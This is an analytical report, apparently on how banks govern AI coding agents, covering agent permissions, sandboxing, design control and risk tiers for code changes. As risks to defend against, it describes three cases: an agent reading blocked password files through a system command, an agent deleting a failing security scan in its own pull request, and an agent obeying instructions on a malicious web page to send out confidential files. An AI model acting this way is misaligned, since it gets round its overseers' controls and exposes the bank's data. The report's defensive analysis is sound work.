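Valentino is relaxed about duplication. When four separate tools for testing screens appeared at BNY within a week, Valentino planned to bring their makers together and combine the best features. If a tool takes an afternoon to make, discarding three wastes little work. This approach works for tools that people show off, as they do at a weekly BNY session with some 600 people, but it works less well for a program that a fraud team relies on and never thinks to mention.

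### From prototype to product

Before October, staff at Goldman who had built something useful passed it to one of the bank's engineers to improve. Haus would ask how an app that someone built alone would cope with a million customers if a data centre failed, what happens when a new version has to work with changes in the systems behind it, how it handles security, and what it does when a customer wants to delete an account. The engineer's work is necessary because somebody can use a prototype for months without meeting any of these problems.

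Suppose a trader has an AI tool write a screen that shows which clients are selling heavily. When its data feed drops out, the screen keeps showing the last figures as if they were current. The trader knows to restart it, but a colleague who borrows it doesn't, and acts on figures that are an hour old. The screen may also show client positions to people who shouldn't see them.

For a proper handover, the bank first names a system owner, because otherwise only the trader can answer questions about the tool. Engineers then work out with the trader what the screen has to do, what happens when the feed fails, and who may see it. The engineers build a version that the delivery pipeline can test and release, the trader compares it with the original, and the bank turns the original off. People tend to forget to turn off the original, and then the two screens show different numbers.

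Engineers would often do better to rebuild the prototype than to tidy up its code, treating it as an unusually clear statement of what the trader wants. If an AI tool wrote the code and the trader never read it, engineers who keep it inherit a program that nobody at the bank has understood. @IT describes a similar division of work at MUFG, where the compliance unit leads on what to build and why, while the systems department and outside partners support it on how.

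Handover also needs engineers. Deutsche Bank (2026) brought more than 4,000 employees together in July for a 24-hour event at which teams built working prototypes with AI. Teams of five would have produced about 800 prototypes. If each took an engineer two weeks to turn into a product, the full set would occupy about 35 engineers for a year. A bank has to drop most of its prototypes before people come to depend on them. BNY's limit of ten colleagues helps by stopping an agent from spreading through a department before anyone has examined it.

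### What a coding agent can reach

A bank that restricts coding tools to engineers still has to decide what the tools may do, for example when an engineer on the payments team asks a coding agent to upgrade a library in thirty programs.

The simplest set-up is to run the agent under the engineer's own login. The agent can then open everything the engineer can, including customer records that the engineer needed only for a past incident. Dashlane's *Finance CISO Guide* warns that agents which inherit an employee's access become "indistinguishable from human users". Dashlane has a commercial interest here because it sells password management software, but the point holds regardless. An agent therefore needs its own identity, linked to a named person who is accountable for it.

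BNY gives its "digital employees" their own logins. One kind finds a weakness in code, writes the patch and submits it to a manager for approval, according to HR Grapevine's *BNY Mellon gives agentic AI 'staff' logins & human managers* (2025). Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) quotes Robin Vince, BNY's chief executive, as saying that with a login and an email address such a system "can essentially operate as a human would inside the environment". That seems to be more access than a coding agent needs. A separate identity is valuable because it lets the bank give the agent fewer permissions than a person. An email address also lets strangers send the agent text, which may contain hidden instructions of the kind APRA warned about.

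The agent's account should then have only the permissions its task requires, a principle called *least privilege*. For the library upgrade, the agent needs to read thirty programs and propose changes to them. It doesn't need customer data, other teams' code or permission to approve pull requests, and its permissions can expire when the job ends. BNY confines each copy of a digital employee to one team, so that none has broad access to information across the company.

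Permissions are harder to set in practice because nobody knows in advance everything an agent will need. The upgrade might, for example, break a shared component that another team owns. If the bank grants wide access to avoid interruptions, a mistake can spread further, but if the agent has to ask every few minutes, the engineer will soon approve requests without reading them. Derek Waldron, JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, called it "an open question exactly how much or how little access to give an agent" and thought banks might have to decide case by case. In a survey of finance chiefs reported by PYMNTS, 43% of those whose firms used or were piloting agents would allow moderate access with human approval, and none would allow full access.

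A developer's laptop is a poor place to run a coding agent because it often holds saved passwords and open connections to other systems. Banks can instead run the agent in a *sandbox*, a temporary, isolated computer that holds a copy of the code and invented test data and can connect only to systems the bank has listed. Isolation matters because restrictions inside the tool can leave gaps. For example, if a bank blocks the agent's file-reading function from opening a folder of passwords, the agent may still be able to print the same files with an ordinary system command while simply trying to finish its task. It can't do this in a sandbox that doesn't contain the folder.

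Connections to other systems need the same care. Many tools now connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to data and software, and BNY keeps a library of connectors that it has approved for internal use. A bank should assess connectors together as well as individually. A connector that reads public web pages and one that reads confidential files can each be acceptable alone, but an agent with both, and any way to send data out, could follow instructions on a malicious page and send the files to an outsider.

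The agent must also have no route to live systems. At Goldman, Devin submits its changes as pull requests like any developer, Argenti said in Observer's *Goldman Sachs’ Marco Argenti On Why Early-Career Workers Are Key to AI* (2025). To enforce this, the bank gives the passwords for live systems only to the pipeline. It must also protect the files that set which tests and scans the pipeline runs. These often sit in the same codebase as the program, so an agent that can edit them could delete a failing security scan in the same pull request as the upgrade. A separate team should approve any changes to them.

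When a coding agent uses an outside model, it sends parts of the bank's code and often error messages, and an error message from a payments system may contain a customer's name and account number. A bank can route every request through a service it controls, as MUFG does with Bedrock, keep real customer data out of the sandbox, and strip out personal details before anything is sent. Private AI (2026), a Canadian software company, announced that MUFG Bank would use its product to find and mask names, account numbers and similar details in emails and call logs without sending the originals to the cloud. That project is for a data platform, not a coding tool, but the method would suit error messages. Software that looks for personal details won't recognise a secret trading formula, so the bank still has to decide which code may be sent out.

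Finally, the bank needs a log of the files the agent opened, the commands it ran and the data it sent, stored where the agent can't alter it. Many banks already collect something similar. Citi can attribute every dollar it spends on AI models to the employee who spent it, Griffiths said in PYMNTS's *Citi CTO Says Agentic AI Progress Demands Speed and Structure*. Deutsche Bank has an internal platform to develop, monitor and control agents, according to CNA's *AI cuts some Deutsche Bank corporate loan decisions to minutes*. Spending records show how much a person used a tool, but not what the tool opened, which investigators need to know after a leak.

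### Why a written ban is not enough

These limits apply only to tools the bank knows about. An employee who can't get an approved tool can open a public chatbot on a phone, describe the problem, and email or retype the answer. The employee benefits immediately, while any harm falls on the bank, perhaps much later. Goldman's October rule frustrated traders because it took away something that made their work faster. Some traders in that position, at Goldman or elsewhere, have probably looked for a substitute.

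Some staff break rules because they can't tell what the rules are. A manager at MUFG told OpenAI that the obstacle when the bank introduced ChatGPT was that employees didn't know how to work with it or which uses the bank permitted. MUFG required staff to complete online training before they could use it.

A bank can partly enforce a ban by blocking unapproved AI services on its own network and laptops, but it cannot block them on personal phones. Providing an approved tool that is nearly as good probably does more, since it removes most of the reason to break the ban. Goldman banned ChatGPT but built its own platform. Argenti admitted that this central approach might have slowed the bank at first and had annoyed people who wanted to move faster.

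Code pasted into a pull request from an unapproved tool looks like any other code, and no scanner can reliably identify its origin. Deutsche Bank's rule that developers are responsible for every line helps because it applies wherever the line came from. The code still has to pass the same tests and review. But the bank may already have lost control of the data the developer typed into the chatbot, and review can't undo that.

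Those checks don't apply to a program that never enters the shared codebase. If the trader's screen runs only on the trader's own computer, there is no pull request to review. The bank's best remaining control is to block unregistered programs from its data feeds, so that the trader has to ask for access. That can work for live data, but any employee who can download a file can still load it into a program on their own computer, as they always could with a spreadsheet.

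## How engineers keep control of system design

A coding agent that can only open pull requests can still change how a bank's systems fit together, because its pull requests may contain design decisions that nobody asked for. Engineers usually lose control of a design gradually and unintentionally, when the agent makes choices that the request left open and reviewers check only whether the code works.

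### A retry that skips sanctions screening

Suppose some of a bank's instant payments fail because another system takes too long to respond, and a product manager wants the software to retry them. An engineer gives a coding agent one sentence: "Retry instant payments that time out, up to three times."

In the existing design, the payments service sends each payment to a screening service, which compares the names with government lists of people and organisations that the bank may not pay. If the names are clear, the screening service passes the payment to the ledger, the system that keeps account balances. The agent adds its retry code to the payments service. When a payment times out, the new code calls the ledger directly, which is the shortest way to finish the job. The program that pays monthly interest already calls the ledger directly, so the agent had a pattern to copy.

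The retry is harmless if the ledger was slow, because screening had already cleared the payment, but if the screening service was slow, the payment goes out unscreened. The agent's tests simulate only a slow ledger, so they all pass, and the team's dashboard shows fewer failures. If the bank sends 400,000 instant payments a day and screening times out on one in 2,000, it now sends 200 unscreened payments a day, any of which could break the law.

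The engineer never decided to bypass screening. The request didn't specify where a retry should start or which failures it should cover, but working code has to define both. The request also didn't specify what should happen if the ledger has taken the money but its reply is lost, in which case a retry may pay twice.

Most design choices that AI agents make are small. One agent adds an outside library to format dates, which gives the bank another supplier to monitor. Another copies the rule for waiving students' fees into a second program, and a year later somebody updates only one copy. A third reads the customer database directly for a report, bypassing the service that hides closed accounts. Each choice is defensible, and a reviewer with twelve minutes will probably approve it. After a few hundred such choices, the system owner can't tell what will break if the bank moves the customer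 database.

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Without Architects*, built a customer-service chatbot three times with Claude Code, changing only the prompt. A prompt for a chatbot that answered product questions from a prepared list produced 141 lines of code. Asking for replies in a fixed data format produced 472 lines, including a retry handler that the prompt didn't mention. Asking for a chatbot that could look up accounts and hand customers to staff produced 827 lines and a database. The prompts asked for rather different things, so the difference in size shows little, and the paper offers the exercise only as an illustration. But Claude Code added the retry handler and the database without being asked, and left no record of why.

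AI-generated code omits needed parts as often as it adds unrequested ones. *Context Before Code* (2026), an experience report on building two systems with AI-generated code, reports that the code usually lacked checks on a user's role and rules for keeping data separate unless the developers had asked for them.

### What studies of AI-written code have measured

The clearest evidence of structural decay comes from *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory test of agents on 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent had to extend its own earlier code to meet new requirements, without any record of its earlier reasoning. The researchers measured *structural erosion*, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with more than ten independent paths through them. They calculated each function's complexity as its number of paths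 times the square root of its length in lines. For example, a function with 12 paths and 100 lines has a complexity of 120. Ten functions with three paths and 16 lines each have a complexity of 12 apiece, or 120 together, so a program made of all eleven functions has an erosion of 50%.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs, and the share of redundant or duplicated lines rose in 75.5%. The agents' code was twice as eroded and 2.3 times as wordy as the code in 473 open-source projects in the same programming language. Asking for clean code in the prompt improved the initial code, but it then decayed just as fast.

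Newer models have come out since that test. On the current leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 at very high effort has 24% redundant lines and 50% erosion, compared with 48% and 76% for Opus 4.7. Part of that gain comes from letting the model work longer, since at medium effort Opus 5.5 has 70% erosion. GPT-6 Astra writes half as much redundant code as GPT-5.5, but its code erodes slightly more. No model passes every test in more than 16.3% of the stages. Nobody looks at the code between stages, which makes the benchmark harsh in a way that matters for banks.

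Projects with people in charge do better. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) compared 74 open-source Java projects that had adopted coding agents with 77 similar ones that had not, from six months before adoption to six months after. The study counted *architectural smells*, warning signs in how a program's parts depend on one another, such as two parts that each need the other to run. Adopters wrote 12.8% more code than expected from the comparison projects, but their smell count rose by only 1.1%, which is well within chance.

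Larsen and Moghaddam cite an earlier study of 806 projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor, which found 30% more warnings from code analysis and 41% more complexity. They suggest this may fit with their own result if agents write more tangled code inside each part of a program but leave the boundaries between parts alone, though they haven't tested this.

I would be cautious about relying on the Java result in a bank. Six months is a short period, and some of the largest projects were left out because the analysis software ran out of memory on them. More importantly, a smell count would miss the retry. A call from payments to the ledger creates no circular dependency, and it is wrong only because the bank intended a different design.

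Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, came closer to measuring intention. They checked 7,480 code changes against rules that open-source teams had already written about which parts of their code may use which others. Agent-assisted changes broke a rule in 5 of 1,728 cases (0.29%), and other changes did so in 9 of 5,752 (0.16%). With only 14 violations in total, the difference could easily be chance, and they estimate that a firm answer would take about 54,000 changes. Violations were rare in both groups, but a bank that merged 10,000 agent-assisted changes a year would still have about 29 at the rate found for such changes.

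Loss of understanding is harder to measure than duplicated code. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in the 1980s that the theory of a program lives in its developers' heads and that documents can't fully replace it. If he was right, a team that merges code it hasn't thought through lacks the theory of its own program. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites a survey of 800 software professionals in which 59% used AI code they didn't fully understand, and an Anthropic study in which people who delegated coding to AI scored 17% lower on comprehension than those who used it to ask about concepts.

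In *Safeguarding Operational Resilience in the Era of AI-assisted Coding*, Bulda and Degtiarenko (2026) use the Cambridge Centre's term "collective forgetting" for the long-run danger that a firm will no longer be able to do the work by hand in a crisis. They work for a software testing company, so they have a commercial interest in the warning. The risk is especially high for old code. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) describes agents that tidy up legacy logic without knowing why it exists. For example, a bank's overnight program might pause for ten minutes at six o'clock because another institution's system restarts then. The pause would look like a mistake to an agent or a new engineer.

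### Deciding before the agent writes

Banks have several ways to keep design decisions with an engineer, and they differ in whether they would have stopped the retry.

| Mechanism | What goes in | What comes out | Would it catch the retry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System owner and design authority | A proposed design | A decision by a named person or group | Only if somebody raises the question |
| Design approval before code | The agent's plan | An approved or corrected plan | Yes, if so small a change needs a plan |
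| Decision record | A decision and its reasons | A dated text file | No |
| Written specification | The required behaviour | A standard for the code and its tests | Yes, if its author mentioned screening |
| Instruction file | Rules in plain language | Text the agent reads before it starts | Probably, with no guarantee |
| Machine-readable architecture | Parts and permitted connections | A file that programs can check | Only if a tool compares it with the code |
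| Structural test | The code and a rule about its parts | A passed or failed build | Yes for some ways of calling the ledger |
| Ownership file | The list of changed files | The people who must approve | No, unless the ledger's list of callers changes too |

The system owner accepts or rejects each proposed design. When a design affects several systems, a large bank will usually also send it to a *design authority*, a group of senior engineers who can turn it down. Either could have quickly rejected the direct call to the ledger. Haus, of JPMorgan's consumer bank, told TechTarget that engineers can ask AI to recommend an architecture but need the judgment to say what the architecture should be. That works when an engineer knows there is a design question. Nobody raised the retry as a design question, and a system owner who waits for questions will not hear about the decisions that agents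 make in the course of other work.

Engineers can make those decisions earlier if the agent writes a plan, and a person approves or corrects it, before the agent writes any code. The plan for the retry would be about five lines long, and one would be something like "on timeout, post the payment to the ledger". Anyone who knows the system will spot the problem there far more easily than in forty lines of code.

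This fails in two cases. Engineers don't ask for plans for changes that look trivial, and a retry looks trivial, so the bank's risk tiers have to flag it because it affects payments, whatever its size. Konrad and colleagues propose thresholds that trigger a review when generated code grows past a baseline, but a forty-line change would fall below any sensible threshold. The agent may also depart from the plan, for instance when the approved approach fails a test, so a person or an automated check has to compare the finished code with the plan.

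An *architecture decision record* is a short text file, kept with the code, that states a design decision, its circumstances and its consequences. It preserves the reason for the decision after the people who made it have moved on. The engineer Michael Nygard popularised the format. For the payments system, a record might read: "We screen every customer payment before posting it to the ledger. We considered screening after posting, to save time, and rejected it because we can't reliably recall an instant payment."

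An architectural decision record helps only if an engineer or an agent reads it and acts on it, and many teams have few records to read. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026) cites a survey of GitHub projects that found low but rising adoption, and about half of the projects that kept records had five or fewer. Language models can help by checking changes against the records. According to Ghimire and Damian, they do this well when the decision is visible in the code. A decision to send payments through screening is fairly visible, but a decision to accept slower payments in return for certainty is much less so.

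### Telling the agent the rules

A specification is a written account of what the software must do, more detailed than a request and longer-lasting than a prompt. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) sets two conditions for the strict version of specification-driven development. All the code in the system must satisfy the current specification, and every intended change in behaviour must begin as a change to the specification, not as an edit to the code alone. Under these rules, an engineer changing how instant payments are retried would first have to add a sentence to the specification, such as "a payment that times out starts again from screening". The team could then test the code against that sentence.

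The weak point of a specification is whatever its author leaves out. The agent's code, as it stands, would meet a specification that gives only three attempts and a two-second wait. A human colleague might fill the gap by asking or by remembering last year's audit. *SDAD* (2026) argues that an agent amplifies ambiguity in a specification, whereas a person would compensate for it. Bulda and Degtiarenko add that when informal prompts replace specifications, testers lose their evidence of how the system should behave and can't tell whether a strange result is a fault.

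Engineers can also write instructions for the agent in plain-text files in the codebase, with names such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads at the start of each session. One instruction might be "Never post customer payments directly to the ledger." *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) found that such files didn't generally help agents complete tasks and raised the cost by over 20%, but that agents followed the explicit instructions in them well. Engineers are therefore probably better off writing a short list of prohibitions than a long description of the codebase.

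Agents do not always follow a project's documented rules. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) measured compliance in 12 open-source projects across 300 tasks and found that it was 67% when the rules were only in the prompt.

The files can also mislead agents. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 rules about dependencies against the code and confirmed that 33 of them (18%) were already false when written, usually because older code broke them. One team told agents not to import a certain library into business code that already imported it 107 times, so the instruction conflicted with the examples in the code. The payments codebase has the same conflict on a smaller scale, because the interest program calls the ledger directly and is allowed to. The instruction would work better if it included this exception and the reason for it.

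A machine-readable architecture describes a system in structured data instead of prose. FINOS, a foundation through which banks share open-source software, has a project for this called CALM (the Common Architecture Language Model). An architect writes a file listing the system's parts, the connections between them and the controls on each connection. A tool can then check, for example, that the description contains no route from payments to the ledger that skips screening.

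*Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) starts from the idea that agents also do better when a description separates structure, constraints and reasons into distinct sections. From their reading of the research, Ghimire and Damian report that structured descriptions help weaker models most. But the file describes the system the architect intended. After the agent's retry, the description is still valid but no longer matches the system. Unless the delivery pipeline compares the two, the bank is left with an inaccurate description of the system it runs.

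### Checks that run on every change

A structural test makes that comparison. Engineers write a rule about which parts of a program may use which others, and the build fails for any version that breaks it. ArchUnit, a free library, lets Java teams write such rules as ordinary tests. Here the rule would allow only the screening service and the interest program to use the ledger's posting library. If the agent's retry uses that library, the build fails within minutes, and the agent will usually read the error and try a different approach.

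The other route may be worse, because if the retry sends a web request to the ledger's address, it uses no forbidden library and the test passes. Checkers also miss more ordinary dependencies. In one benchmark that Ghimire and Damian cite, ten checkers found an average of 77% of the dependencies in the test code. A failed check also helps only if teams act on it. In an industrial study that Ghimire and Damian describe, teams had removed fewer than half of the violations after four months, and architects often changed the model to fit the code.

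Sharma's system automatically turns instruction files into checks and reports each violation to the agent while it works. Compliance rose from 67% to 88.3%. When a model was instead asked to reflect on whether it had obeyed, compliance was 50.3%. Sharma divides rules into two types. A program can verify the first type from the layout of the code. The second type concerns intent, and these rules go to a second AI model that issues warnings but doesn't block anything. The rule "Screen every payment before it reaches the ledger" doesn't fit neatly into either type because it concerns the order of events while the software runs.

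An ordinary behavioural test is better for that kind of rule. The test sends a payment to an invented name on a practice sanctions list, stops the screening service from responding, and confirms that no money moves. It catches the retry however the agent implemented it. But someone has to think of the test, and the agent that overlooked screening in the code also overlooked it in the tests. The screening team should write the test once, and the pipeline should run it on every change to payments.

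Better still, the ledger could reject any customer payment that arrives without a clearance number from the screening service. The retry would then fail the first time anyone ran it. This protects against mistakes by tired engineers as well as agents, without relying on anyone to read anything. However, it requires changing every program that sends customer payments to the ledger, which may take several years at a bank with a forty-year-old ledger.

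An ownership file lists which team must review changes to each folder in the codebase. The platform that hosts the code will not merge a change until someone from each team whose folders it edits has approved it. The retry edits files only in the payments folder, so the platform requests review from a payments colleague and not from the people responsible for sanctions, even though the harm occurs outside that folder.

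Combining ownership files with the structural test fixes this. Suppose the screening team owns a separate file that lists the programs allowed to call the ledger. For the build to pass, the agent has to add payments to that list, and the edit sends the pull request to the screening team for review. Ownership files still become outdated after reorganisations. They are also much less effective when the named owner is a group of forty people, any of whom can approve the change.

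How much of this a system needs depends partly on its architecture. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) compares the changes agents made to two codebases with different architectures, and finds that the architecture affected how much the agents disturbed the structure. Instructions to the agent made a difference in only one codebase, while an AI reviewer that considered whether related code sat together made a difference in both. A rule that works well in one of a bank's systems may therefore do nothing in another, so the system owner has to check whether it works.

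### Farrag's case for specifying first

Farrag argues that banks and other firms should put most of their effort into specifying the software. After reviewing 67 sources, Farrag found that individual developers often work faster with AI, but their organisations' software becomes less reliable. Farrag concludes that the binding constraint is "specification discipline, not model capability".

The reasoning comes from transaction cost economics, Oliver Williamson's theory of why firms sometimes buy a service on a loose agreement and sometimes insist on a detailed contract or do the work themselves. Tighter control is worthwhile when the work has little value elsewhere, when the other party is hard to predict, and when the dealings are frequent enough to spread the cost. Farrag thinks AI-written code meets all three conditions. Code for one bank's ledger is of little use to another, the same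 prompt can produce different code twice, and engineers use the tools all day. Williamson's contracts guard against parties who pursue their own interests. Farrag concedes that code generators have no interests of their own, but argues that their unpredictability justifies the same safeguards.

Farrag recommends more control as the stakes rise. Reviewing the code afterwards is enough for an isolated change in new code where a fault would be cosmetic. An isolated change in a mature codebase needs a written description and some tests. For changes that affect several parts of a system, people should approve a formal specification before the AI generates any code. Code that handles payments, logins or personal data also needs a project "constitution", a set of rules that all code generated later must follow. The retry looks like an isolated change, but it processes payments, so under Farrag's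 guide it would be subject to the constitution, which is where a rule about screening belongs.

Farrag tried the approach with 14 experienced engineers in three web development teams at one company. They worked as before for two months, then spent two months using Spec Kit, GitHub's open-source tool for writing specifications and giving them to agents. Median time to deliver a feature fell from 8–12 working days to 6–9. Rollbacks fell from 2–4 a month to none or one, and the share of changed lines that the teams reverted within two weeks fell from 12–18% to 6–10%. Writing the specification took 45 to 90 minutes for a medium-sized feature. A team that delivers ten such features a month would spend 7.5 to 15 hours on specifications, which is worthwhile if it avoids two rollbacks of a payments system.

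Farrag says the figures are approximate, and there was no comparison group. The AI models may have improved during the four months, and the teams knew they were trying something new. None of the three projects belonged to a bank. It is also hard to separate the effect of a specification from the effect of an engineer thinking about the change for an hour, though the distinction might not matter to a bank.

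Model capability still seems to be a constraint. In *SlopCodeBench*, 15 models worked from identical specifications, and each fully solved between 2% and 14.8% of the stages. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested two agents with and without project instructions and found that they failed at real tasks because they lacked programming skill, not knowledge about the project. Better models clearly help with writing code that meets its specification.

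But the agent that wrote the retry produced competent code for an incomplete request, which is a different kind of failure. I think Farrag is right on this narrower point, because however well an agent programs, it can't account for what a bank has promised its supervisors unless someone has written that down where the agent can find it.

### Whether the agent could be the architect

The opposite view is that banks are building elaborate controls for a temporary weakness in AI agents. If agents learn to design systems as well as senior engineers do, they can make these decisions and record the reasons themselves, and human approval becomes a delay.

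There is evidence that AI agents can do software architecture. In Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026), agents and two senior engineers each redesigned the live editing part of a document tool called Proof, which kept crashing. The engineers scored 89 and 96. Claude Fable 5 scored 91, and Opus 4.7, an earlier model from the same company, scored 33.5. The result covers only one system and two engineers, though. The agents were also asked to rethink the design, whereas the hard part of the retry was noticing that it involved a design.

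A strong current agent might well read the screening code, see that payments pass through it, and send the retry the same way. Rules were rarely broken in Ghimire and Damian's projects, which suggests that agents mostly respect boundaries they can see. That is a good reason to make the boundaries visible, but the bank still needs the checks because it can't tell in advance which few changes will break the rules.

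Agents are already useful for drafting records of design decisions. *Context Matters* (Gupta, 2026) tested models on decision records from 750 open-source projects and found the best balance of quality and effort when the model was shown the last three to five records. In *GADR* (2026), an agent drafted records from transcripts of design meetings and found about 18 of the 23 decisions that experts had identified.

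It sometimes recorded a tentative idea as a settled decision. In one record, for a computer game, it added a requirement to support 500 simultaneous connections, which nobody in the meeting had mentioned and which came from another project's record. A false reason in a bank's decision record could do lasting damage, because the next agent will read it as fact.

The architects in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), a focus group study, let AI write the records but insisted on human judgment for the reasons behind each decision. I think the records can also help when the agent's reasons are wrong. If the agent has to list every new connection, library and copied rule in its pull request, the list for the retry would include "payments now posts to the ledger", and a reader who knows the system would question that entry whatever explanation followed.

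Some design decisions depend on reasons that are not technical. When the screening service is down, the bank can hold customers' payments until it recovers, reject them at once, or switch to a slower backup. An AI agent can set out these options, estimate how many payments each would delay and recommend one. Holding payments angers customers, and the choice depends on how much of that anger the bank will tolerate to stay within the law. The system owner and the compliance staff must make that choice before anyone asks for a retry.

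## Sorting code changes by risk

A bank can't give every change the scrutiny that the payment retry needed, and most changes don't need it. So it has to decide, before anyone has read the code, how much human attention each change gets.

### Why neither extreme works

*SENTRY* (Arulpragasam, Henrysson and colleagues, 2026) reports that about four people approve each change request at Royal Bank of Canada and that a review takes ten minutes on average. If each approver spends ten minutes, a bank that makes 200,000 changes a year spends about 133,000 hours on approvals, the full-time work of more than 80 people. Much of that time goes to the wrong changes. The person requesting a change fills in a questionnaire that determines its risk rating, and these ratings flagged only 20% of the changes that later caused major incidents. An approver who doubts the rating has ten minutes to look up dependencies,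 past incidents and test evidence in separate systems.

Coding agents add to the load. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amount of code in each change submitted by a person at Meta rose by 105.9% in a year, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Together that is about three times as much code per developer, and the researchers attribute most of the growth to coding agents. The share of changes reviewed within a day fell. A bank with the same growth would need about 250 full-time approvers to keep reading at the old pace.

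Some firms stop all code changes regardless of risk. Amazon's Prime Video, for example, has used blanket deployment freezes, according to *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026). These freezes delay minor fixes as long as major rewrites.

Skipping human review altogether fails because automated checks find only the problems somebody thought to test for, and the retry passed all of its own tests. Banks could hardly choose this option anyway, because the EU's Article 17 requires an independent check of each change. *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Dutch bank ING involves a person in every approval decision.

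Some pull requests aren't ready for review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who review code. Few objected to AI-written changes as such. They wanted a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, evidence beyond the automated tests, an author who answers questions, and someone to look after the code once it is merged. When these are missing, the reviewer has to do the author's work, which the researchers call "reviewability debt". The respondents described what they think they would do, and they may behave differently on a busy day. But a bank can easily turn some of these expectations into entry conditions. For example, the delivery pipeline can send back a pull request that names no owner before a reviewer spends any time on it.

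### The OCC's four tiers

In November 2026, the OCC published a framework for its examiners that sorts uses of AI into four illustrative tiers. It sets no requirements for banks. Crowell & Moring lists the tiers in full.

| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly, with partial or full autonomy; hard to reverse; large effect on customers or finances | Autonomous payment agents; real-time credit decisions; release of fraud holds; market access |
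| 2: High | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision; a person on the loop; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting; messages an agent sends to customers; handling of money-laundering alerts; code assistance for "internal code or data access changes" |
| 3: Moderate | Supports a decision, with a person always in the loop; little sensitive data; reversible | Document summaries for credit memos; research help |
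| 4: Low | No exposure of customer or financial data; no direct action; full human control | Internal productivity tools; code assistance; general staff questions |

Code assistance appears in both Tier 2 and Tier 4. When a developer asks an assistant how to format a date, reads the answer and types it in, the tool belongs in Tier 4 because it receives no customer data and changes nothing by itself. A coding agent that edits the rules on which staff may open customer accounts belongs in Tier 2. GitHub sells both a completion tool and a coding agent as Copilot, so a bank that lists "Copilot, low risk" in its inventory has not distinguished between them. Crowell & Moring advises banks to look at a tool's permissions and what it could do to live systems.

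The Tier 2 example, "internal code or data access changes," could cover any change to the bank's own code, which would put nearly every coding agent in Tier 2, or only changes to who can access code and data. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the OCC gives no scoring formula and no fixed set of controls for each tier. A bank therefore has to choose a reading and be ready to defend it. The broader reading seems safer for any agent that submits changes on its own.

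However the bank interprets the risk tier, it applies to the tool, not to each change the tool makes. An agent that can open pull requests across the codebase has the same permissions whether it is editing a help page or a lending rule, but the change to the lending rule needs much more attention.

### Kang's framework

*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) presents a framework for sorting each task an agent receives. Kang, who works for the cloud consultancy DoiT International, built it mainly around the Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy on AI risk. That policy requires human participation or oversight when AI serves "strategic" functions, which include approving credit, account openings and transfers. The framework describes every task on four dimensions, applied here to three of Kang's sample tasks.

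| Dimension | Possible values | Change the credit approval threshold | Update the transfer screen in the mobile app | Add a field to an internal log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory impact | Strategic, non-strategic | Strategic | Non-strategic | Non-strategic |
| Customer proximity | Direct, indirect, internal | Direct | Direct | Internal |
| Reversibility (without harm to customers) | Irreversible, partial, full | Irreversible | Full | Full |
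| Data sensitivity | Personal, business, public | Personal | Business | Public |
| **Result** | | **Tier 1** | **Tier 2** | **Tier 3** |

Kang's tiers are separate from the OCC's, and there are only three. The algorithm works through these rules in order and stops at the first that fits:

1. The task affects a strategic function: Tier 1.
2. It affects customers directly: Tier 2.
3. It affects customers indirectly and involves personal data: Tier 2.
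4. It affects customers indirectly and the bank can't reverse it: Tier 2.
5. The classifier's confidence in its own answers is below a set threshold: Tier 1.
6. The changed code is one step from a strategic function on the map of which programs depend on which: Tier 1.
7. A longer path connects it to a strategic function: Tier 2.
8. Anything else: Tier 3.

In Tier 1, the agent waits for a person to approve its plan, and a person also authorises the release. The plan approval would have exposed the retry. In Tier 2, the agent writes and tests the change alone, and a person approves the release. Kang calls this "human-over-the-loop", but the person is in the loop in the OCC's sense because the release needs their approval. In Tier 3, the pipeline releases the change without human approval and monitors it afterwards. Kang also specifies the evidence that the bank must store for each tier.

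In the paper's fictional walkthrough, lowering a loan threshold takes about four hours from start to finish, adding a date filter to the mobile app takes 45 minutes, and adding retry logic to the delivery pipeline takes eight minutes. The same kind of edit in a payments system could break sanctions law, so the bank has to sort changes by what the code does.

### Testing the guarantees

Kang claims that the algorithm has three properties. *Totality* means that every task gets exactly one tier. *Monotonicity* means that raising any of the four risks never lowers the oversight. *Fail-safety* means that the algorithm never puts a task in too lenient a tier if the task's description is correct or the classifier detects its own uncertainty. Totality holds because the last rule covers all remaining tasks, but monotonicity and fail-safety do not hold for the rules in their printed order.

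Suppose an agent changes a routine that converts currencies for a staff report. The change is non-strategic, internal and fully reversible, and it uses business data, so none of the first four rules applies. The bank's records on the routine are incomplete, so the classifier's confidence falls below the threshold and the low-confidence rule sends the change to Tier 1.

Now suppose the same routine, with the same incomplete records, also supplies the exchange rate in the customers' app. Customer proximity rises from internal to direct, so the rule for direct effects on customers sends the change to Tier 2, and the algorithm stops before the confidence check. The change is now riskier but no longer gets a human check on its design, so monotonicity fails. Fail-safety fails too, because the routine might also feed credit decisions that are missing from the records, in which case the change belonged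 in Tier 1.

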